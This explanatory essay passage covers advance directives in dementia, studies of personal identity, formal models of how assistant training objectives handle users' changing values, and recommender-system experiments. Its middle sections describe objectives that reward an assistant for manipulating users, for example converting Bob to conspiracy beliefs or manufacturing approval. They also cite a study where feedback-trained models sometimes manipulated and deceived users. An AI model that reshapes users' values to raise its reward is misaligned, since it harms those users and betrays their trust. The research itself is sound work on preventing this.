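Doctors face a version of this question when a patient with dementia has an advance directive, which is an instruction people give while competent about how to treat them once they can no longer decide. In the best-known example, the medical student Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who read mystery novels but lost her place from day to day. He described her as one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, years earlier, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. If she caught pneumonia, following the directive would mean withholding antibiotics that might give her more of a life she was enjoying.

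Dworkin argued that respect for Margo's autonomy requires doctors to follow the directive. He was defending precedent autonomy, the authority of a decision made in anticipation of losing the ability to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and they end when the person can no longer have the feeling, so there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she once loved. Critical interests concern whether what a person values comes about. A sailor may want his wooden boat to survive, for example, and others can preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought that Margo likewise still has her interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia, although she no longer understands that interest.

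The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sides with the present patient. She first objects that doctors' decisions can affect only the present and the future, so they can do nothing for interests that Margo has left behind. The example of the sailor's boat answers this fairly well. She also objects that if dementia destroys enough of a person's psychology, the patient may be a different individual from the one who signed the directive, who would then have had no authority over her. But this would make directives useless in the cases people write them for. *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* argues that if directives don't apply when people are no longer themselves, they never apply.

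The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, agrees with Dworkin that earlier wishes take over below some threshold of ability, but she thinks he sets the threshold too high. His test is whether patients can act on their convictions, which requires both having values and being able to carry them out. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to organise a family visit but still value her family and be able to say why. Jaworska argues that such a patient's present values have authority, and that whoever decides for her should help her act on them. On this view, if Margo still values anything in this sense, her directive should not decide whether she gets the antibiotics.

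*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further, arguing that respect for autonomy requires honouring only the desires currently attributable to the person. *Advance Directives* proposes asking which preferences are authentic instead of weighing autonomy against kindness. It judges authenticity by a version of Christman's test of whether a person feels alienated from their preferences.

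### Losing a value and revising it

*Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) identifies a problem with any view that gives all authority to either the earlier or the later self. Ms. Bell, who has dementia, used to care about keeping certain heirlooms in her family, but now enjoys giving them away to neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she still cares about making people happy, and at 88 she no longer cares about anything. On a later version of Jaworska's view, the later self has authority as long as she is able to care, so keeping the heirlooms in the family doesn't count among Ms. Bell's interests at 85 but does again at 88. It seems strange for an old value to stop counting and then count again because she has lost interest in something else.

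He therefore asks about each value separately. A past value keeps its authority only if the person is not answerable for losing it. People are answerable if they can still understand and appreciate their reasons for holding the value, so that it makes sense to ask them why they changed their minds. In another of his examples, Mr. Amato used to think privacy was essential to a dignified life. Now he has dementia, and he walks around his care home half undressed and doesn't mind. If he can no longer grasp why he cared about privacy, he has not changed his mind about it, and his earlier view still counts in deciding what is good for him. So does his present enjoyment of the other residents' company. When the two conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining what the earlier Mr. Amato would want if he could see his present life and knew that he was about to live it.

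For people without such impairments, the same test favours the present self. Franklin-Hall's reason is that people make up their minds over time, so treating their values as judgements at all means letting a later judgement replace an earlier one. If we weighed the two as equals, nobody could revise a value. His argument doesn't depend on later judgements being wiser, since sometimes they aren't. It applies even to people who were busy with other things and let an ideal fade without deciding anything, as long as they could still think about it and say why it no longer moves them.

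That reasoning fills a gap in the case for present values. Someone who merely drifts from one value to another has not gained better information, but her ability to reconsider the old value is a reason to follow the new one. The argument is limited, though, because Franklin-Hall is discussing what is good for a person and deliberately sets aside who has the right to decide.

### Judgements of who is still the same person

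The idea of a "later self" relies partly on the feeling that someone is no longer the person they were, which is familiar to relatives of people with dementia. Psychologists and philosophers have tested what causes this feeling.

In the first of five studies in *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. Each participant read one version of what happened to his mind, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average was 2.3 when nothing changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he lost either his memories of his own life or his desires. It passed the neutral midpoint only when he lost his moral conscience, where it was 4.8.

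In the second study, 209 people rated how different someone would be after taking a pill that permanently changed one trait, from 0 per cent (the same person) to 100 per cent (completely different). Changes to moral traits averaged 61 per cent and personality 52, while desires, memories and perception averaged between 37 and 41. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, a page in a database of replications, lists a successful one by Feldman and Wong in 2025. These ratings suggest that most people would consider Alice much closer to the same person if she stopped liking salad than if she stopped caring about other people.

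The direction of a change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. The usual example of a changed man is Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people one of two versions of the story, in which Phineas went either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), ratings averaged 3.26 for the change for the worse and 2.61 for the change for the better, although the two changes were the same size.

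He then did the same with Parfit's nobleman. Another 140 people read either the original story or a reversed one, in which a young man who opposes socialism binds himself to keep the land and later wants to give it to the peasants. A low score again meant agreeing that the old man could release his wife from her promise. The original averaged 3.63 and the reversed version 2.85, so people were more willing to let him out of the promise if he had become more generous.

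All four averages are below the midpoint of 4, so even in the original story people leaned slightly towards saying that the nobleman was the same man and could release his wife. Some of those who disagreed may have meant only that he had changed a great deal, as people do when they say that the army made someone a different man. Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change is part of what makes someone the same person or a reason to distrust such intuitions. If it is a bias, it would be a bad one to build into an assistant. A designer who admires dieting would tend to think that Alice had been corrupted if she quit her diet, but that she had finally become herself if she started one.

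Jennifer Rowe, a commentator in the *Neuroethics Symposium*, suggests a further test. She thinks people might be more willing to call the new Gage the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. If she is right, Gage's old self seems lost partly because he did not endorse the change.

### What carries over to Alice

Alice is a competent adult, and her values mostly change a little at a time. Dworkin's argument for following Margo's directive doesn't apply to Alice, because he gives the earlier self authority only when the later self has lost her autonomy. Philosophers who disagree about Margo's antibiotics therefore have little reason to disagree about Alice's burger.

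Weakening connectedness does not give Alice's earlier self more authority either. Between March and September, she loses few of her connections, so she is clearly the person who gave the instruction and can cancel it, as the general can cancel his order. Between 25 and 45 she may lose most of them, which makes it less clear both that she can speak for her younger self and that her younger self could decide what she eats. An assistant that treated a note from twenty years ago as more binding because its author was gone would repeat the problem that Beck found in the nobleman's document.

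Parfit's exception for clouded judgement carries over in a weaker form. When Alice is hungry on a Friday evening, it justifies a waiting period no longer than the one she agreed to beforehand. By Sunday her judgement is clear, and if she cancels then, the assistant is no longer bound by its promise.

A user's old value can still matter to her, and the assistant's records can help her judge it. Franklin-Hall argues that someone with total amnesia but no other impairment is answerable for the values she adopts from then on, because she can examine her old reasons if somebody tells her what they were. Most users will have forgotten much of what they cared about ten years ago. An assistant that kept their own words could let them reconsider an old value without giving it any authority over them.

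The case of the soothed Alice remains harder. She can still understand why her health once frightened her, so by Franklin-Hall's test she is answerable for no longer caring, but he leaves aside whether manipulation would change the verdict. Korsgaard would presumably doubt that the change was Alice's own. That doubt weakens the case for following her new value, but it does not give the Alice of March authority over her, since the earlier Alice never considered what the later one now knows. It also gives the assistant another reason to disclose its influence before relying on her contentment.

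The medical dispute will apply directly to some users. Someone who starts using an assistant at fifty may develop dementia at eighty and no longer be able to explain or even recognise what she used to value. The assistant may then have the fullest record of those earlier values. If it has been replacing old notes with new ones for thirty years, her family may be unable to find out whether she would have minded being seen half undressed.

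## What each rule rewards when an assistant is trained on it

Training can produce an assistant that acts as though Alice's earlier self has authority over her later one, even if it has none. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so to make an assistant follow one of the five answers, developers have to turn that answer into a rule for scoring behaviour. A rule that sounds sensible can reward behaviour that nobody intended. Carroll and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what several such rules would reward.

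### A reward function that can change

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is where it is and which rooms are dirty, and the actions are moving and cleaning. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A reward function scores every step, perhaps +1 for a clean room and −1 for hitting the cat. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps, called the horizon.

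The vacuum cleaner's scores never change. To allow for scores that do change, Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything in a person's mind that affects how they would score the assistant's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Alice can therefore score the same dinner differently in March and in September, and she could have given it yet another score if she had changed in some other way.

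They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Developers then have to choose which state's standards to use for scoring. They still face this choice if they treat Alice's mind as one more part of the situation, like the dirty rooms. The obvious way to do that is to score each step by her cognitive state at the time, which already chooses one rule over the others.

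### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob and believer Bob score each action as follows. The rewards for doing nothing come from another example in the paper with the same mathematical structure.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
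|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, ordinary Bob would score a policy of never showing him the theories at 30 and a policy of always showing them at −300. Believing Bob would score the same policies at −300 and 300, respectively. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose developers score each step by the values Bob has during that step. He starts as his ordinary self, so the first theory scores -100, but every later one scores 100.

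| Number of steps | Total if the assistant never shows them | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

Converting Bob gives a higher total score from the third step onward. Over *n* steps, the assistant scores 10*n* points if it leaves him alone and 100*n* − 200 if it converts him, a difference of 700 points after ten steps. It can learn to convert him without any interest in conspiracy theories, simply by finding through trial and error in training that converted Bobs give higher scores.

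One defense of the rule is that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a believer. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up a person's welfare over time and compare one self's scores with another's. Pettigrew's weighted sum also depends on such comparisons, which are hard to make. Another reply is that the numbers must be wrong, because ordinary Bob should object more strongly the longer he would spend as a believer. But if he may raise his objection until it outweighs the believer's gains, the believer may raise his own scores in response, and so on without end.

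Another example shows how much the rule relies on these comparisons. A person has two possible states of mind and in both prefers that the assistant do nothing. In the ordinary state, they score doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the influenced state, they score everything 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The rule therefore favors influencing the person, which they would reject in either state.

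Developers can't easily avoid these problems by trusting only the uninfluenced self. In the example that supplied the rewards for doing nothing, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, but energised Diana scores it at 100. Every number is the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would side with the energised Diana and the ordinary Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

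### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt their other main example from Parfit, whose own youthful wish to be a poet faded. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His assistant could motivate him to, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

An assistant that scores every step by Derek's initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there. Derek would initially have rated this outcome very highly, but once he has to write the poems, he scores each step at −10, so fifty steps total −500 by the wishes he has at the time. Carroll and colleagues point out that this total could be arbitrarily low without changing what the rule recommends, because the rule's score depends only on his initial wishes.

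Derek's assistant gains nothing from his new dislike of poetry, but causes it as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. The example therefore also refutes a natural argument for judging by initial wishes, that an assistant will leave a person's values alone if it has nothing to gain from changing them.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could use. In the table, R(xₜ; θ) is the score that someone in cognitive state θ would give to step *t*. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₙ at the end. P₀ is a probability if the assistant does nothing. Each objective favours the policy with the highest expected value of its formula. The last two columns give that policy for an ordinary Bob and an ambitious Derek.

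| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θₜ) | Convert him, if there are at least three steps | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θₙ) | Convert him | Push him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θ₀) | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σⱼ P₀(θₜ = j) R(xₜ; j) | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
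| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θₜ), but θ must develop as it would under P₀ | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | R(xₜ; θₜ), one step at a time | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θᵖ), for one chosen state θᵖ | Depends on θᵖ | Depends on θᵖ |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no θ scores below doing nothing, and that cannot be improved for one θ without loss to another | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

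Real-time reward comes closest to following the user's present values. Its appeal is that the person living through each moment judges it. Its weakness is that the assistant can help decide who that person will be, as Bob's case shows. A defender of present values could fairly object that they wanted the assistant to serve Alice as she is now, and to update if she changed, without counting the approval of selves it might create.

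A version of initial reward in the paper's appendix fits this description better. At every step the assistant plans ahead using only the person's current values, and it makes a new plan when those values change. Under this version, the assistant leaves ordinary Bob alone. It pushes Derek into poetry but stops once he dislikes it. But it also keeps feeding theories to a Bob who already believes them, so it wouldn't help him out of that state if someone else had put him in it.

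Plain initial reward, without the replanning, corresponds to holding users to earlier commitments. It is meant to make later changes in their values irrelevant to the score, so that the assistant has no reason to cause them. The assistant can still cause them, as in Derek's case, and the rule can also produce lock-in. If Bob is a believer when the scoring starts and later recovers by chance, the assistant's best policy is to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his initial values would encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

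These failures are worse than anything in the case for commitments, because the initial reward objective binds the user to everything they valued on the first day. Alice's instruction about Friday burgers covered only one activity, expired in June and let her cancel on a Sunday. A developer could write an objective with those terms, but none of the eight has them.

Two of the objectives discount changes that the assistant caused. Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the values the person would probably have had by then without the assistant. This doesn't hold Alice to the values she had at 25, because her values would have developed anyway. But it doesn't stop the assistant from influencing people. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so the rule scores every step by that ambition and rewards the assistant for pushing him into poetry.

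Constrained real-time reward lets the assistant please the person at each moment but forbids it from influencing her values. Each way her values could develop must be as likely as if the assistant had done nothing. This is stricter than Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, which applies only to a person's average values. It also prevents the assistant from helping her change in ways she has asked for, such as learning to enjoy running. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this constraint.

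The rationale for final reward is that people often judge best in hindsight. But because it scores the assistant only on the person's later approval, it gives the assistant an incentive to manufacture that approval. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. In Derek's case, the assistant pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he once again admires poets when he gives the final verdict.

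Privileged reward uses the wishes a person has in one state of mind as the standard, for example those Alice would have if she were calm and fully informed. If developers choose that state well, Carroll and colleagues don't object to the result. But the cases of Bob and Diana show that developers can't determine the right choice from the numbers. Pursuing the wishes of the chosen state can still lead a person away from it, as happens if developers choose the ambitious Derek's wishes.

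The other two answers have no exact counterpart among the eight. Weighing past, present and future selves would require a score that combines several selves' judgments of the same step, using weights that someone has chosen. Natural-shifts reward combines judges, but it weights each state of mind only by its probability of arising. The model could accommodate Pettigrew's sum, since it allows any score that depends on the whole history.

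Questioning a change with the user is harder to fit into the model, which assumes that the assistant already knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change them. Such an assistant would learn nothing from asking Alice what had happened over the summer, so the question would be just another way to influence her.

### The objectives in current training

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods come close to several of these objectives, though few developers would say they had picked one. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles using real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The memory benchmarks of 2026 similarly score each reply by the user's latest state, although they test assistants rather than train them.

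Chatbots usually learn from human feedback. People compare complete answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This resembles final reward, because someone who judges an answer after reading it may already have been persuaded or flattered by it. If a whole answer counts as one step, it also resembles myopic reward, because training optimises only the next reply. A developer who learned what a user wants at the start, then trained the assistant over long simulated conversations to maximise it, would be using something like initial reward. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can infer the person's state of mind from what it observes.

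The incentive to influence users has also appeared in an experiment. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described further training a safety-trained model to earn a thumbs-up from users. The model's reward rose, but very rarely it also behaved manipulatively. In one case, the user, Pedro, had a drug addiction that was recorded in the assistant's memory.

### Why the horizon matters

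Bob's assistant converts him only if it counts at least three steps, which suggests training assistants to look only a short way ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why long horizons are dangerous under real-time reward, but they also show why short ones aren't safe.

The theorem concerns a simple case with finitely many situations, two states of mind, no randomness, and an action within the assistant's reach that permanently changes the person. Let *r*₀ be the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can earn without changing the person. Let *r*₁ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy can earn after the change, as judged by the changed person. If *r*₁ is greater than *r*₀, every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

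This is because changing Alice loses reward once, while the changed Alice gives more reward in every later exchange. If the change loses 1,000 points of reward through complaints and cancelled orders, and the changed Alice gives half a point more per exchange, the assistant recovers the loss after 2,000 exchanges. At ten exchanges a day, that takes 200 days, which is short for an assistant meant to serve someone for years. The theorem applies equally whether the changed Alice is better served or merely easier to please.

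The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the assistant stops, though the arithmetic is similar. It also describes only what the best possible policy does. Actual training may stop well short of that, so a long-horizon system won't necessarily find such a policy.

Clickbait shows the problem with short horizons. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait whenever the user trusts it, because the loss of trust falls outside its horizon. A system that looks further ahead will choose real news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a system learn to make people dependent on it, which takes too many steps to be rewarded under a short horizon.

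There may be no safe horizon in between, because different kinds of influence are rewarded over different ranges of horizons. In one constructed case, influence becomes the best policy at a horizon of 6 steps and stops being so at 16, so a developer who tested the system only at 5 and 20 steps would miss it.

Developers can also misjudge how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked one video at a time by predicting how long the user would keep watching, but that prediction depended on everything that happened later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as one that plans ahead. A chatbot trained on whether users renew their subscriptions could likewise have a long horizon, even if its developers thought of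 each reply separately.

### A veto for every possible self

Because each of the other objectives can leave some version of the person worse off than if the assistant had never existed, Carroll and colleagues propose one that can't. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every θ,

where EU(π; θ) is the expected total reward of the policy as judged by someone in state θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD then picks a policy from this group that nobody could improve for one θ without making it worse for another. The assistant may influence people, but only in ways that all their possible selves accept.

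The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. It needn't compare how strongly the different selves feel, because each self only compares the policy with doing nothing.

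The rule allows nothing in Bob's case, because ordinary Bob's total falls by 110 points every time the assistant shows him a theory, so he vetoes any policy that ever does it. That is the right result for Bob, but Diana's trainer can't do anything either, for the same reason. Similarly, the Alice who wants to be healthy would veto ordering the burger, and the Alice who wants the burger would veto being reminded about vegetables, so the assistant would do neither and Alice would phone the restaurant herself.

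The veto also extends to selves who never exist. If an assistant could make Alice hate exercise, the Alice who hated it could veto helping her train for a race, even if the assistant never tried to change her mind. The more powerful the assistant, the more possible selves it has to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious. They suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, its developers should ask whether to build it. That seems too demanding for a personal assistant, since almost anything useful will displease some possible version of its user. But the rule could still serve as a warning. When an assistant's policy fails the test, some version of the user would have been better off without it, and developers should be able to explain why they went ahead.

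### When the assistant's record lags behind

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies a different danger. Its assistant holds the user back by acting on a record of what they used to value, without planning to change anyone.

The model represents the user's values as a point V and the assistant's record of them as a point M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in present conditions, and it moves as society changes. At each step the user's values change by

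α(M − V) + w(E − V),

plus smaller effects from friends and random exploration. The first term is the assistant's pull towards its record, and the second is the user's own learning from experience. The record updates by the rule

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t),

so a λ near 1 means that the assistant keeps up with the user, and a λ near 0 means that it relies on old information. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", although they admit that the name is unusual and that one could see it as a kind of influence.

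For a single user in steadily changing conditions, the equations have a simple solution. The user's values end up behind E by the distance that E travels in

(1/w)(1 + α/λ)

steps. With the default settings for the simulations, which are w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, the lag is 40 steps. Without any pull from the assistant it would be 20. If the record updates twice as fast, the lag falls to 30, and if λ rises to 0.5, it falls to 24. Even a record that copied the user's values at every step would leave a lag of 22, because it would still be one step old. Faster updating therefore offsets most of the lock-in in this example, but not all of it.

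Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in these conditions, the total error always grows with α, so any fixed strength above zero adds error. Drawing on Pettigrew, they interpret this to mean that an assistant that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. They also simulated 1,000 user-assistant pairs facing sudden changes in what society demands. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

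Users in the model use an assistant more when M matches V more closely, so someone whose values the assistant has held back sees a good match and keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation, a strongly influenced population stayed badly adapted after an extreme shock but kept using the assistants heavily. The same thing could happen to Alice if her assistant kept describing her as someone who worries about food, and she kept finding the description accurate partly because she had heard it so often.

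They propose weakening the pull and updating the record faster whenever the user falls behind E. But a real assistant can't observe E. It would need some way to know which values suit a person's circumstances, which is a large part of what the five answers disagree about. Tomašev and colleagues concede that developers would have to rely on substitute signals, and that rapid updating might make the system swing back and forth.

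Much of the result also follows from the model's assumptions. The assistant can pull users only towards their past, and E is always the right direction, so the pull can do little except harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society sometimes moves in a harmful direction, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to old values could then protect people. They also assume that everyone has an assistant with the same settings and that the population is fixed, so no new generation arrives. Values in the model change in proportion to the pull on them, which rules out people who react against pressure.

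The model cannot represent a lapse, either. When Alice wants a burger on a Friday, the model can only represent this as a change in V, and a fast-updating record would change with it. An assistant with a high λ would seldom hold her to values she had given up, but it would also have forgotten her commitment by Saturday. The model also cannot represent the case in which Alice's assistant soothed her into a new attitude, because that assistant led her to an attitude she had never held.

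### How far such models can guide developers

Both models leave out things that matter in practice. Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward functions as given, but developers have to estimate them from what people say and do, and may mistake a craving for a value. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even for an assistant that knows everything. That is a fair point about whose values to serve, but it leaves open how an assistant should behave when it is unsure which Alice it is dealing with.

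Their definition of influence depends on a comparison with doing nothing, and that baseline is as hard to specify here as it was for Kanwal and Tran. The model also can't directly represent a person's preferences about how their own preferences change. Daniel, who set out to love jazz, and Elsa, whose cult taught her to love it, could have identical reward functions at every step, so the model gives no basis for calling one change legitimate and the other not.

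The examples are tiny and their numbers are invented. Each one proves that an objective can fail, since that takes only one counterexample, but not how often it would fail. An objective that goes wrong with Derek might work well for almost everyone who asks for help with a diet, and Carroll and colleagues observe that people manage to help each other acceptably without a settled theory of changing selves. Bob also becomes a believer after one step and stops believing as soon as the assistant leaves him alone. If real users are much harder to change, the assistant will lose more reward while changing them and will take longer to make up the loss, or may never make it up.

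## Do recommender systems change what people want?

Bob is a made-up example, so it takes experiments to find out how easily software changes real people. Researchers have run many on recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees and have a much longer history than assistants with memory.

### How a feedback loop works

Suppose Alice opens a video app. Its recommender scores the available videos by how likely she is to watch them and shows her the highest-scoring ones. She mostly picks from those, because she can't pick a video she has never heard of. The company then retrains the recommender on records of what she watched, which changes the scores. If she watched two burger videos because nothing else on the list appealed to her, she may see four the following week. She then has more of them to pick from, and the cycle repeats.

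Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated this loop using the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each simulated person took a recommended item with a fixed probability, and otherwise chose from a mixture of popular, familiar and random items. Under every recommender tested, each person's choices became less varied over time, even though people who relied more on recommendations could seem to have more varied tastes at the end of the simulation. The decline was much the same however often people accepted recommendations, so part of it may come from the simulation's rules for people's own choices, which favour items they have chosen before.

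### What is shown, chosen and wanted

A loop like this can change what Alice sees, what she chooses and what she wants, and a record of her viewing doesn't separate these effects. Suppose she watches three in ten of the burger videos she sees. If the app shows her twenty a day instead of ten, she will watch six instead of three, even though her taste for them hasn't changed. To find out whether she wants them more, one could offer her the same list of videos before and after the increase and see whether she chooses differently, or ask her.

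In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) followed 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month. For two weeks, a browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab on some users' computers, so YouTube's records suggested an interest in news that these people had not shown. YouTube recommended more news to them and they watched more of it, but a survey afterwards found no effect on their political participation, the accuracy of their beliefs or their hostility towards the other party. Other users saw a banner reminding them of the benefits of news, which had no observable effect on what they watched.

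*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on an imitation of YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four shared the slant of the video they had just watched, and for others three did.

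*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on those three experiments, found that with the slanted recommendations, the share of chosen videos that were liberal rose by 5 percentage points among liberals and fell by 13 among conservatives. People clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so even the larger change could come almost entirely from which videos were offered. Effects on policy attitudes were mostly too small to detect, and the few significant ones were 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

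Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and few people change their minds about gun control that quickly. The experiments are good evidence that a few slanted recommendations don't quickly radicalise most viewers, but Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, which did find changes in opinion. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed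 the final survey.

Of these, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About half of each group had to switch, so Gauthier and colleagues could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept the feed they had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
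|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Switching off moved the index by only 0.02, although that comparison had three times as many people. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect of switching on, since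 Democrats' views hardly moved.

Neither switch changed people's partisanship or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how they feel about their own party and about the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The opinions that did change also differ from values. Someone can rank crime above health care in August because of what they have been reading, and still care about the same things as in June.

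### Why switching off may not undo the effect

The accounts people follow help explain why the effect seems to work in only one direction. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed conservative posts about 20 per cent more often and political activists' posts 27 per cent more often, but posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often. Some people who switched the algorithm on then began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts its user follows, so these activists' posts would keep appearing there after the user switched the algorithm off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts as before.

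*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports the idea that the accounts people follow can change their opinions. In an experiment during the 2024 American elections, researchers recommended five online creators to each young adult based on their interests. Some participants could also earn money by answering quizzes about the creators' non-political posts. Among those offered this incentive, people who were recommended progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged and moved left on policy.

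However, nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off were a different group from those who switched it on, and differences between the groups may have affected the results. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and its users were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to remove such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

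Their explanation would also account for a well-known null result. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. These people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But over three months, their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. The experiment only switched the algorithms off, so it couldn't measure any effects they had already had. Gauthier and colleagues point out that polarisation did fall in a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed.

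If followed accounts do preserve the effect, a company that wants to measure how its algorithm changed users would have to compare them with similar people who never used it. Turning the algorithm off and waiting for users to change back wouldn't work. Undoing the change would be even harder, because users chose to follow these accounts and may like them. But the company could list the accounts that a user began to follow after the algorithm promoted them, and let the user decide which to keep.

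### Changing the order of posts

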